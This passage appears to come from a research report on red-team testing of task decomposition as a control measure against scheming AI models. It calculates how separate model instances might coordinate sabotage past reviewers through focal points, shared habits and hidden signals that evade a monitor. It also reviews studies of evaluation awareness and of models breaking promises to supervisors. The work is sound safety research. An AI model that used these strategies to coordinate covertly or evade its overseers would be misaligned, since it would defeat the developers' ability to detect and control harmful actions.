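The drawback is that eight cells divide the available rounds by eight. This matters most when a safeguard works well and the red team never succeeds. If the true success rate is *p* and the rounds are independent, the probability of no success in *n* rounds is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability equal to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

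The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gave the rule for *n* above 30 and recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication and might conclude that it never happened.

If all 240 rounds are played at full access and none succeeds, the bound is 3/240, or 1.25%. If they are split into eight cells of 30 and none succeeds, each cell's bound is 3/30, or 10%. Each of those eight bounds has its own chance of being wrong, so for all eight to hold at once with 95% confidence, each has to rise to about 16%. The University of York describes a two-sided version that sets the probability of no success at 2.5% instead of 5%, which raises the bound for 30 rounds from 10% to nearly 12%.

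The eight cells measure the effects of affordances much better when successes are common, because every round contributes to every main effect. With success rates around 40%, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points when comparing 120 rounds with 120 others, and about 25 when comparing two single cells of 30 rounds each.

Testers could save rounds by running only four cells of 60 rounds each, one for each affordance alone and one for all three together, but this design can't separate the effect of knowledge from the interaction between planning and memory. With the figures in the table, it would put the effect of knowledge at 20 points instead of 35.

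It therefore makes sense to start at full access. If the team never succeeds, the testers can use the remaining rounds to lower the bound. That bound also covers the weaker cells, to the extent that the upper-bound argument holds. If the team succeeds, the testers can move to the other cells to find which affordance made the difference.

All these figures depend on the rounds being independent. O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a business statistics textbook, states that the rule of three requires independent events with a constant probability. People who play repeatedly violate both conditions. They learn, so their chance of success changes between rounds, and they bring the same skills and blind spots to every round. If a team has settled on a poor strategy, its thirtieth failure adds little evidence beyond the first few.

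Suppose eight teams play 30 rounds each, and the correlation between any two rounds by the same team is 0.2. A standard correction divides the number of rounds by 1 + (30 − 1) × 0.2 = 6.8, so the 240 rounds carry about as much information as 35 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1.25% to about 8.5%. In the extreme case, where each team either always fails or always succeeds, the testers have only eight observations and the bound is about 31%.

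Using new people in every round would avoid the problem, but the ten-piece job needs ten executors each time. The four cells without memory would take 4 × 30 × 10 = 1,200 people, compared with the 103 volunteers who played the whole Relay Game. In the cells with memory, the same people have to return, so the testers should measure the share of teams that ever succeed instead of counting rounds. To put an upper bound of 10% on that share, each of these cells would need 30 teams, or 300 returning people.

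## Can separate instances follow one plan without talking?

In the ten-piece job, two people who know they hold the critical pieces succeed in 20% of rounds without a plan and 81% with one. Real instances never discuss a plan, but their shared weights may lead them to make the same choices anyway. To decide whether to let the people plan, testers need to know how often instances make the same choices without communicating, and how often people do.

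### Agreeing first and separating afterwards

*Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs* (Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues, 1988) describes a verifier with limited computing power that questions two provers with unlimited computing power to find out whether a statement is true. The provers may lie and can agree on any strategy beforehand, but once the questioning starts they can't exchange messages or see each other's conversation with the verifier. The paper compares them to two suspects who have prepared a joint alibi and are questioned by police in separate rooms. Because the suspects can't anticipate every question, the police can check one story against the other.

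In a test of decomposition, this would be a pre-agreed strategy at the full grade. The provers also share an endless list of random digits, so they can coordinate choices that look random to the verifier. Ben-Or and colleagues allowed them this much because a proof has to hold against the best possible liars.

One of the paper's protocols shows that separation still limits what the provers can do. The first prover commits to a bit (a 0 or a 1) by sending it in scrambled form, and the second later supplies the number that unscrambles it. The verifier tosses a coin to decide how the scrambling works and tells only the first prover the result. To change the bit afterwards, the second prover would have to send one number for heads and a different one for tails. It doesn't know how the coin fell, so the trick works at most half the time. If the verifier repeats the procedure ten times, the chance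 that the trick works every time is less than one in a thousand.

A plan therefore can't help with anything the trusted process draws at random after the planning and shows to only one executor. Suppose the process renames the four possible changes separately for each piece, so that A in piece 3 might be C in piece 7. Two executors who have agreed on A would then match only by chance, 25% of the time. This defence fails if the executors can describe a change by what it does, because they can then agree on that instead of a name.

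Reviewers can also adapt to a plan. Game theorists model this as a team with a common goal facing an adversary. *Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (von Stengel and Koller, 1997) introduced the team-maxmin equilibrium, which is the best outcome the members can secure when each randomises separately. According to *Team–maxmin equilibrium* (2016), it can describe a single agent controlling several resources that cannot communicate, which is close to the position of a scheming model and its instances. *Considering the Difference in Utility Functions of Team Players in Adversarial* (2025) explains that the matching concept is the correlated team-maxmin equilibrium when the members can link their random choices.

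The difference between the two can be large. Suppose the reviewers of the ten-piece job can look for only one of the four changes in each round, but always find it if it is there. They know the executors' strategy but not how any random choice turns out. The two critical executors know who they are, and the other eight do nothing.

- If both executors always make change A, the reviewers look for A and the executors never succeed.
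- If each picks A or B by tossing their own coin, they both land on the change that the reviewers aren't looking for in 25% of rounds. No strategy with separate random choices does better. Spreading the choices evenly over all four changes lowers the rate to about 19%, because the executors match less often.
- If they follow a shared list of random letters, they match every time and the reviewers look for the right letter in one round out of four, so they succeed in 75% of rounds.

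Testers who allow a plan must therefore also decide whether it may include a shared random list. A fixed rule such as "always A" may do well against reviewers who never adapt but fail completely against those who do. A stateless instance has no such list, because anything that changes from round to round has to reach it through its input.

### The partner outside the room

In 2019, a research team at OpenAI was studying debate, in which two experts argue about a hard question in front of a judge who knows less. One expert defends the right answer and the other a wrong one. The dishonest debater often avoided being refuted by using an ambiguous phrase in one sense and later in another. The researchers wanted the honest debater to be able to question a copy of the opponent from before the later exchanges and show the judge any inconsistency. Their debaters were people, who can't be copied the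 way software can, so the team had to find a substitute.

The team proposed using pairs of people instead. One member of each pair leaves the room while the other two debate. A debater who suspects that the opponent has shifted a definition to suit the argument can challenge it. The opponent's absent partner then gives their own definition, which should differ from the opponent's if the opponent has shifted. The challenger's partner tries to tell which definition came from whom, and a correct guess wins the debate. The team had not tried the method when they published it, and they expected it to need more work.

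Readers soon found weaknesses in the check. One pointed out that the absent partner could defeat it by predicting how the debate would go and giving the answer the debater would prefer by then. Another noted that in a simpler version, with yes-or-no questions and a loss for any pair whose answers differ, the partners could agree always to say yes. The same reader suggested reversing the question at random for one partner, so that one might be asked whether an animal is a dog and the other whether it is not a dog. A pair that always said yes would then contradict itself. This is the same defence as renaming the changes for each piece, and it also fails if the partners can tell whether the question has been reversed.

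The proposal also shows why a person is an imperfect substitute for a copy. Two honest people may answer an obscure question differently, and one reader worried that a debater could exploit this to make an honest pair look inconsistent. Identical copies with the same input would presumably disagree less. But another reader observed that one copy doesn't know everything the other knows. Two copies given different puzzles would each work alone and learn little about the other's puzzle. Two instances of a model likewise start with the same habits, but working on different pieces of a task may lead them to different choices.

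### How often two executors match

If two executors choose independently and with the same probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃ and *p*₄, the chance that they choose the same change is

*P*(match) = *p*₁² + *p*₂² + *p*₃² + *p*₄².

If two executors each choose independently and evenly among four options, the chance that they pick the same one is 4 × 0.25² = 25%. If both favour A, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the chance rises to 0.49 + 0.03 = 52%. If both follow the same plan, it is 100%. This shared preference therefore closes about a third of the gap between even choices and a plan, although neither executor has tried to coordinate.

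A strong preference makes a match less likely if the executors don't share it. If one favours A and the other favours B, each with probability 0.7, they match only 16% of the time, which is worse than choosing at random. This could happen with two people who have different tastes, or with two instances whose pieces lead them to favour different changes. The table applies these rates to the earlier example, in which reviewers catch 10% of altered pieces and executors who know only the splitting scheme alter all ten.

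| How the executors choose | Match | Success if they know the cut | Success if they know only the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different favourites | 16% | 13% | 6% |
| Evenly | 25% | 20% | 9% |
| Same favourite | 52% | 42% | 18% |
| By a plan | 100% | 81% | 35% |

A plan matters more when harm depends on more pieces. If three critical pieces all need the same change, executors match 6% of the time when they choose evenly and 35% when they share the favourite. With five pieces, the figures are 0.4% and 17%. With a plan, they always match, so a test that allows one may exaggerate the risk only modestly for a job with two critical pieces but far more for a job with five. Developers who can choose how finely to divide a job would want to know how the number of critical pieces affects the risk, but a test with a plan would hide that effect.

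The executors may also have to agree on whether to act. Suppose each of the two critical executors independently decides to act in one round out of ten. Both act in 1% of rounds, but only one acts in 18%, which risks detection for no gain. On average, they alter 20 pieces for every joint attempt, compared with two if they agree on the rounds in advance. Testers who tell the red team to attack in every round remove this difficulty, so they may overestimate a model that attacks only occasionally.

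### When the executors have to differ

Identical weights are a handicap if the harm requires different choices. Suppose that one critical executor must make change X and the other change Y, and that their inputs give them no way to tell themselves apart. If each chooses X with probability *p*, they succeed with probability

2*p*(1 − *p*),

which is never more than 50%. It reaches that maximum when *p* is one half. If the model favours X nine times out of ten, the rate falls to 18%, and if it always chooses X, the rate is zero. Two people may do much better without any plan. If one prefers X nine times out of ten and the other prefers Y as strongly, they differ 82% of the time. A human test would then overestimate the risk because the people have different tastes.

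The limit disappears when each instance can tell from its piece which instance it is. Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser showed in *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols* that one fixed set of answers, with no memory, can play every prover if each question identifies the prover it is for and includes the verifier's earlier messages to that prover. Because the questions differ between provers, the replies can too. Likewise, if pieces 3 and 7 are always critical and the executors know it, identical instances can follow the rule "X in piece 3, Y in piece 7" and succeed every time unless they are caught.

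Numbers help much less if the instances don't know which other piece is critical. Suppose the trusted process numbers the ten pieces at random and the executors follow the rule "odd numbers make change X, even numbers make change Y". Of the 45 possible pairs of critical pieces, 25 contain one odd and one even number, so the rule succeeds in 56% of cases. No fixed rule does better, and tossing a coin gives 50%. This calculation doesn't address whether an instance can recognise the critical pieces from their contents.

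### Focal points in people and models

The favourite in the calculation may be a focal point, an option that people or models choose independently because it stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the idea to explain how people coordinate without communicating. Suppose two people win a prize if they name the same number between 1 and 100. If they chose at random, they would match 1% of the time, but many people choose 1, 50 or 100, so matches are more common.

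Mallen and colleagues asked in 2024 whether a model could carry out a strategy across separate runs. Two studies from 2026 measured how well instances coordinate in simple games. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with around 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, with 14 questions for each city. The experiment used three sets of instructions. Under "pick", participants simply chose an option. Under "guess", they tried to name what a partner had chosen, and under "coordinate", both partners won points if they chose the same option. Each model answered every question 30 times in each of three random orders.

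The study measures agreement with the coordination index, the chance that two randomly chosen participants gave the same answer. If *n* participants answer and *m*ⱼ of them choose option *j*, the index is

CI = Σ *m*ⱼ(*m*ⱼ − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1)).

For example, if 35 of 50 people choose A and five choose each of B, C and D, the index is 1,250 divided by 2,450, or 51%, close to the 52% in the earlier calculation. Aharon and colleagues then multiply the index by the number of options. This normalised score is about 1 when people spread their choices evenly, and equals the number of options when everyone chooses the same one. The table gives the average scores for people and for two families of models, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, with no extra advice in the prompt.

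| Questions and instruction | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

The models' lead is largest under "pick", when nobody is trying to match. People follow their own tastes and agree little more often than chance, while instances of the same model often agree by default. Once people know they have to match, they agree as often as Qwen, or nearly so, and the gap with Llama narrows. This suggests that testers who forbid a plan should at least tell the executors their changes have to match. Otherwise the test would compare people following their own tastes with instances that agree by default.

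The Nottingham results are less certain than the table implies. Aharon and colleagues write that when they pooled models from three families, people clearly outperformed the models there under "guess" and "coordinate". They also write that people stayed ahead when all the models came from one family, but in their own table Llama is ahead under both instructions and Qwen is ahead under "guess". Basing a decision on which side won in Nottingham would be unwise.

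The models coordinated less well than people on some questions. When people trying to coordinate chose between winning champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing, they mostly chose money and scored 4.33 out of a possible 5. The models most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71. From a list of times in the week, people agreed on Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. From a list of years that included 2000, which stands out to most people, models often chose 1979 because it was the only prime number. Aharon and colleagues attribute people's advantage to culture and context, and find that models rely more on structure, such as the middle of a range or the order of a list.

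People and models may therefore each agree among themselves and still disagree with each other. When the researchers pooled answers from people and OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B under "coordinate", the score was 0.54 lower than for people alone in Amsterdam and 0.87 lower in Nottingham. If testers who are short of volunteers fill the empty places with instances, the mixed team could match less often than either group would by itself.

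Raising GPT-oss's reasoning setting from low to medium or high brought no clear gain and sometimes made results worse. The larger model often produced a long argument and then chose the first option listed, which is a poor way to match a partner who sees the list in a different order. In a separate bargaining game, GPT-oss-120B coordinated better than GPT-oss-20B, but more reasoning again made no difference. The main analysis covers open-weight models that are well behind the current frontier, so stronger models may be able to reason their way to a match.

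A shared hint can greatly improve coordination or make it worse. When Qwen models were prompted to answer as someone from the relevant city would, their "coordinate" score rose from 1.92 to 2.80 in Amsterdam and from 2.14 to 2.31 in Nottingham. When they were prompted to prefer an option unlike the others, their Nottingham score fell to 1.69. A human team's plan can fail in the same way if the executors interpret it differently, so testers should check that a plan produces matches before they treat it as a guarantee.

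Using models from one family raised agreement substantially, because their answers varied less. The Llama results combine three models with different weights, and the Qwen results combine two, so instances with identical weights would probably match more often than these figures suggest. But they could also match less often, because every participant saw the same question, while executors see different pieces of the task and don't get a list of four changes to choose from.

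### When one instance reads another's text

Shirnin and Kudelya (2026), in *For Your Eyes Only*, a preprint about a word game, tested instances that shared weights. One instance receives two words, is told which is the target, and writes a description of each. A separate instance of the same model reads the descriptions and has to name the target. Each pair of words comes up twice, with the target swapped, and counts as a success only if the reader is right both times, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time.

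The researchers ran seven models on 300 word pairs, with and without a concealment rule. The rule told the writer to avoid anything an uninformed reader would recognise as a deliberate signal. Another model then inspected the descriptions, and the last column of the table counts every round it flagged as a failure.

| Model | No concealment rule | Concealment rule | Rule, with flagged rounds as failures |
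|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 96% | 92% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95% | 65% | 64% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 96% | 54% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98% | 24% | 23% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 80% | 39% | 37% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 97% | 39% | 37% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 69% | 9% | 5% |

The high scores without the rule mean little, because the writer could state the answer. With the rule, most models did far worse, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed close to perfect. Some of the low scores may reflect the test's limit on output length. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 24%, but it often didn't finish its descriptions within the limit, which the researchers counted as a failure, so its score doesn't show that its instances couldn't coordinate.

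Shared training also seems to matter. In a smaller comparison, Shirnin and Kudelya took 30 word pairs on which three models had each succeeded with copies of themselves, then paired each writer with a reader from another family. Success rates fell from 100%, which the selection guaranteed, to between 40% and 83%. These figures are rough because there were only 30 pairs, but they suggest that the models' conventions carry over only partly to other families.

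The reader in the game sees what the writer wrote, whereas executors in decomposition never see one another's work. The results bear most directly on a weaker form of decomposition, where one executor's output becomes part of another's input, as the players' notes did in the Relay Game. Developers who pass work along this way can't assume that the executors are isolated, and a red team should be free to plan how it will use the connection. If nothing passes between executors, the study offers only indirect evidence that copies of a model understand one another unusually well. It also had no human players, so it can't show whether people would do better or worse.

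Both roles also had the rules and instructions to cooperate. Shirnin and Kudelya caution that their results don't show that such coordination would arise in ordinary work where nobody has asked for it. A scheming model would have to form the goal of coordinating on its own. The researchers also used the setting that makes a model's output most predictable, and instances with more random output may coordinate less well.

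### One sheet for every executor

This evidence doesn't justify treating instances as if they had met and agreed on a plan for a particular job. A closer human equivalent of shared, fixed weights is a single sheet of general rules that the red team writes before it sees the job and gives to every executor. The sheet can list different actions for different kinds of piece, just as one model can respond differently to different inputs. But it can't address executors by name, because that would give them separate roles that identical instances don't have. For the same reason, each executor should make any random choices with their own dice, not from a shared list.

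The sheet still favours the people if the model has no such rules in its weights. They can write "always make change A" and match every time, whereas the Llama models in Aharon and colleagues' study scored 2.50 under "coordinate" in Nottingham, which is a 50% match rate for a question with five options. A test with the sheet therefore gives a high estimate. If executors have no sheet but know they have to match, the estimate may be too high or too low.

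Testers can narrow the range by measuring the model's match rate separately. They would give instances different pieces, ask each to choose between harmless alternatives, and calculate the coordination index from the answers. This requires no volunteers, and comparing every answer with every other gives a more precise estimate than running instances two at a time. If the instances match 60% of the time and the red team succeeds in 81% of rounds with a sheet that guarantees a match, the adjusted estimate is 0.6 × 81%, or about 49%. This calculation is valid only if the sheet helps the team solely by guaranteeing a match, and not also by, for example, telling the executors which pieces to attack.

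The measured rate could also be too low if a scheming model recognised the measurement and chose more randomly than usual. A model may have different habits when choosing among harmless alternatives than among harmful ones. Testers who can't rule this out have a reason to keep the unadjusted 81% as their cautious figure, even though no instance has seen the sheet.

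## Can an instance work out how the task was split?

Matching changes do harm only if they fall on the two critical pieces. The red team that succeeds in 81% of rounds knows which pieces those are because the testers told it. A real instance would have to work this out itself, and how much the testers should reveal depends on how well it could do so.

### Four things an executor might know

Suppose the ten-piece job is to write the software for an online shop. One executor's entire input is an instruction to write a function that checks whether two pieces of text are identical. The function might compare passwords, in which case sabotage could let a thief in, or it might only remove duplicates from a mailing list. An executor might know any of four things:

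- **Splitting in general.** Developers sometimes split jobs, so the request may be a fragment of a larger one.
- **The splitting scheme.** Each piece is one function, for example, and about two in ten are critical.
- **The actual cut.** The shop's software consists of these ten functions, and these two are critical.
- **Its own piece.** The function it has to write is the password check.

An executor can know some of these things without knowing the others. It may recognise a password check without knowing anything about the other nine pieces, or it may have seen the full list and still be unable to tell which of two similar functions it holds. To decide whether to attack, an executor needs to know about its own piece, and the other information matters mainly because it helps with that. The success rates given so far for executors who know how the task was split assume that they also know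 which piece they hold.

A model could learn these things from published descriptions in its training data, from clues in the piece, or from training on the same system. The table shows what it could learn from each source in principle.

| Knowledge | Published descriptions | Clues in the piece | Training on the same system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting in general | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |
| The splitting scheme | If someone describes it | In part, from one example | Yes |
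| A cut made afresh for each job | No | Only by guessing at the other pieces | No |
| A cut reused for a recurring job | If someone describes it | Only by guessing at the other pieces | Yes |
| Its own piece | No | Yes | Only by making clues easier to read |

### Published descriptions

A model that has read about a splitting scheme must still connect it to the piece of the task it is given. This takes what researchers call out-of-context reasoning, the use of facts from training that don't appear in the input. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) traces the idea to Berglund and colleagues, who in 2023 trained a model on descriptions of Pangolin, a fictional chatbot that speaks German. When they prompted the model as Pangolin, it answered in German. In 2024, Treutlein and colleagues found that a model could work out a fact from many training examples, none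 of which was enough on its own.

An executor faces the reverse of the Pangolin task, since it sees an example and must recognise which description fits. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested this in *Out-of-Context Abduction* with three fictional chatbots. Pangolin answers in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 300 questions and answers that described the chatbots but included none of their replies. They then gave the model a conversation in which its own earlier replies followed one chatbot's pattern, and asked it what its name was and how it behaved.

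Of the three chatbots, GPT-4o reliably named only Pangolin. After seeing Axolotl's replies, it was less likely to call itself Axolotl than before it had seen any. It was better at describing the behaviour than at naming the chatbot, and the smaller GPT-4o mini struggled with all three names. This suggests that a model may notice something odd about a piece of a split task without linking it to a splitting scheme it has read about. But GPT-4o is well behind current models, and a splitting scheme might be easier or harder to recognise than a chatbot's habits.

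Trained-in facts can still change what a model does. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during its training, before any safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents about the grader, the automated process that scores a model's work. One copy's documents claimed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and the other's that it rewarded honesty. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time when trained on the claim that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when trained on the claim that it rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

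The models acted on these facts although the prompt didn't mention them. An executor could presumably act on a published splitting scheme in the same way. However, the researchers deliberately trained the models on documents that stated the facts directly, whereas a real scheme might appear in a handful of papers within a much larger training set.

A model may also have learned a rule without recognising that the rule applies to it. For *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues wrote 164,470 documents about an invented family of models called X100, which add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being tested. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B on the documents and on edited examples, and found that it used the symbol more reliably when its instructions identified it as an X100 model. On one set of multiple-choice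 safety questions, the rate rose from 0.5% to 18.9%. An instance might likewise have learned that a certain developer splits jobs by function without recognising that it is working for that developer.

Combining two such facts is a known weakness of language models. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews earlier work in which models answered two separate questions correctly but failed a question that required both answers. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) finds that models can learn to combine facts without writing out the steps, but only with a lot of training data. Writing out the steps makes the task easier, so this weakness protects developers least when an executor has room to reason before it answers.

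### Clues in the piece

An instance may be able to infer the purpose of its piece from variable names, a comment or the kind of data the piece handles. Research on whether models can tell a test from real use gives some idea of how well they might read such clues, because both tasks require inferring a wider situation from limited text. Telling a test from real use is part of situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in. Laine and colleagues tested this ability with short excerpts of text in their 2024 Situational Awareness Dataset.

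In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. After each record, they asked the model up to five questions, such as whether the exchange probably came from a benchmark. They chose the questions separately for each model, because questions that work well on one model can work badly on another. Each record's score was the share of "test" answers.

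The study's main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen test record scores higher than a randomly chosen record of real use, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The 12 models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. The newest model from each of three companies did better than that company's older ones.

These scores may overstate what an executor could infer. The models knew what question they had to answer and read whole records, including replies, while an executor starts with one input. But the scores would be too low if a model deliberately guessed badly, which Li and colleagues did not test for.

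The models' judgements also depended on who had written the replies. In a separate comparison of six models, the writer's identity explained about 11% of the variation in scores for real conversations. All six rated the conversations with replies by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. In decomposition, the trusted process writes every input, so an instance can use style as a clue only if the pieces are written differently, for example if the process describes critical pieces more carefully than the others.

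Many smaller models rely on a prompt's layout. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 open-weight models on a similar task. The best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. On 5,733 prompts in which tests and casual requests could each look like the other, the best score fell to 0.622, and Google's Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508, barely better than guessing. Gemma had been treating almost anything laid out like a benchmark as a test.

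A trusted process could remove such clues by giving every piece the same layout. This may not help for long, since *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) finds that larger models rely less on layout and more on context. A request for a password check must still describe checking passwords, whatever its layout. Rewording the pieces is also unreliable. When Nayan and colleagues paraphrased the questions in another dataset without changing their meaning, accuracy fell in some models and rose in others.

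An executor may notice a clue without mentioning it. Donnelly and colleagues cite UK AISI's results for two successive Claude models. When UK AISI asked after an interaction whether it had been a test, Opus 4.5 recognised tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. But Opus 4.5 raised the possibility unprompted in 11.0% of cases, and Opus 4.6 in only 2.3%. Testers who searched an executor's written reasoning for remarks about the split could therefore conclude that a newer model knew less about it than an older one when it actually knew more.

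Examining a model's internal activity may help, but not yet enough. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier used the internal activity of six models to separate test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 for each model. Donnelly and colleagues set the harder task of predicting from a model's internal activity whether it would go on to use the § symbol. Their best method had a median score of 0.717 across four sets of prompts, and on one set it did little better than guessing.

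Recognition can also be uneven. The model used the symbol in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but in only 5.0% of answers to HarmBench, which tests models with harmful requests. It used the symbol in 14.8% of ordinary conversations, although some of those may have resembled tests. An executor might similarly recognise one kind of critical piece almost every time and another kind hardly ever, so a single average could mislead the testers.

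None of these studies asked a model to infer the rest of a job from one piece. Telling a test from real use is a choice between two categories, and models have probably seen many examples of both in training. An executor trying to work out how the task was split would have to guess what the other nine pieces contain. Judging whether its own piece is critical is closer to what these studies measured.

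### Training on the same system

A model trained as an executor in the decomposition system may learn the splitting scheme even if it is unpublished. If the model is rewarded when the reassembled job works, it could also learn which kinds of pieces tend to decide the outcome.

Models seem to learn about the systems that train them. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) studies reasoning about grading and oversight. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that such reasoning increased in o3 and newer models during training meant to improve their capabilities, in games as well as in tests. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a training run in which awareness of being tested rose from 2% in an early version to 20.6% in a late one. In Højmark and colleagues' experiment,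 versions of o3 from later in training also responded more to what they had read about the grader.

This evidence concerns grading, which affects a model's reward in every task. Whether a piece is critical affects the reward only if the developers score the whole job or score critical pieces differently. If they score each piece separately by the same standard, training does less to teach the model which pieces are critical.

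Published descriptions and training may also reinforce each other. In a second experiment, Imran and colleagues trained GPT-4o in stages on answers in which a growing share of the words began with vowels. A copy that had already been given the description of Axolotl picked up the pattern more strongly than one that hadn't. A model that had been given a description of a scheme for splitting tasks might likewise learn more from working within it.

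A model can't learn a fresh random split in training, but if the developers reuse one split for a recurring job and train the next model on the records, that model could learn the split before it receives a piece of the task.

### From a clue to an attack

Suppose a clue appears in 90% of critical pieces and 10% of the others, and an executor knows that two pieces in ten are critical. When the executor sees the clue, it should put the chance that its piece is critical at

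(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 69%.

Without the clue, the chance is about 3%. The executor needs to know the scheme to calculate this. If it believed only one piece in a hundred was critical, the same clue would raise the chance to just 8%.

If the clues are independent, the executors of both critical pieces will each see a clue in 81% of rounds (0.9²). An average of 0.8 executors per round, out of the other eight, will also see a clue and raise a false alarm. A red team that has been told how the task was split doesn't miss critical pieces or raise false alarms.

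Suppose, as before, that the executors have agreed on change A and that reviewers catch 10% of altered pieces. If executors alter a piece only when they see the clue, both critical pieces must show the clue and get past the reviewers, which happens (0.9 × 0.9)² = 66% of the time. Each of the other eight pieces has a 1% chance of showing the clue and getting caught, so all eight pass with probability 0.99⁸, or 92%. The overall success rate is about 61%.

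With a weaker clue, which appears in 60% of critical pieces and 15% of the others, the same strategy succeeds only 26% of the time. The executors would do better to ignore the clue and alter all ten pieces.

| What the executors know | Best strategy | Success |
|---|---|---|
| The actual cut | Alter the two critical pieces | 81% |
| The scheme, with a strong clue | Alter pieces that show the clue | 61% |
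| The scheme, with a weak clue | Alter all ten pieces | 35% |
| The scheme, with no clue | Alter all ten pieces | 35% |

The strong clue has an AUROC of 0.90, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6's score at recognising tests. The weak clue has an AUROC of about 0.73, close to that of the best open-weight model in Nayan and colleagues' first task. These comparisons only give a sense of scale, because a model's skill at recognising tests may not carry over to recognising critical pieces. Still, they suggest that a modest improvement in recognition could make a useless clue dangerous.

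The number of pieces matters even more. If the job has 100 pieces and two are critical, executors with the strong clue succeed about 25% of the time, because about ten of the other pieces also show the clue. Executors who know how the job was split still succeed 81% of the time. A test that reveals the split therefore overestimates the risk by 20 percentage points for the ten-piece job and by 56 for the 100-piece job. Developers relying on this test would see no benefit from splitting the job more finely.

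Clues may not be independent. Whoever writes a job may use revealing names throughout or not at all, so the two critical pieces may both contain the clue or both lack it. If the pieces always match, both executors recognise their pieces in 90% of rounds instead of 81%, and success in the ten-piece job rises from 61% to 67%.

### How much to reveal

The evidence supports telling the red team that the task has been split and how the splitting scheme works. A model could plausibly learn both from published descriptions or from training, and facts learned in training can affect its behaviour without appearing in the prompt. Sharing this information may overstate the ability of a model that has read about the scheme but fails to connect it with its own piece, as GPT-4o failed to do with two of the three chatbots. But withholding the scheme risks underestimating the model, because people who don't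 know how many pieces are critical can't judge how useful a clue is.

The evidence doesn't support showing the red team how a job was split if the trusted process makes a new split for each job. But if the developers reuse a split and the model may have trained on records of it, the red team should see that split, because the model may know it too.

The testers should give each executor its piece exactly as an instance would receive it, clues included, and let the person judge whether it is critical. But people may miss clues that a model would notice. To allow for this, the testers could measure how often the model recognises critical pieces, then give each executor a card that is right as often as the model is. In the example, the card would read "critical" for 90% of critical pieces and 10% of the others, and the executors would know these rates. The testers would then have to remove the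 clues from the pieces, because people who used both the clues and the card could do better than the model.

A scheming model might hide what it recognises, so the testers can also play some rounds in which the red team knows how the task was split. If the team succeeds in 61% of rounds with the card and 81% when it knows the split, the estimate could rise by 20 points if the model recognised its pieces perfectly.

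## Does anything carry over from one round to the next?

People who play 20 rounds learn which attacks the reviewers catch and stop using them. A stateless instance may be unable to learn this way. Whether the red team should be allowed to remember earlier rounds therefore depends on how much memory helps an adversary, and on whether a deployed model has a substitute for it. Game theorists have studied the first question by modeling players who forget.

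### The absent-minded driver

In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) describe a man in a bar planning his drive home. His home is off the second exit of the highway, and getting there is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both exits, he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same to him, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another. He therefore can't plan to pass the first and take the second, and needs a single rule for both.

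If his rule is always to exit, he earns 0, and if it is always to continue, he earns 1. He does better by leaving the choice to chance. Suppose he continues with probability *p* at each exit. He gets home with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and ends up at the motel with probability *p*², so his expected payoff is

4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

His average payoff is highest at *p* = 2/3, where it is 4/3. He then gets home 22% of the time. A driver who remembers gets home every time and earns 4.

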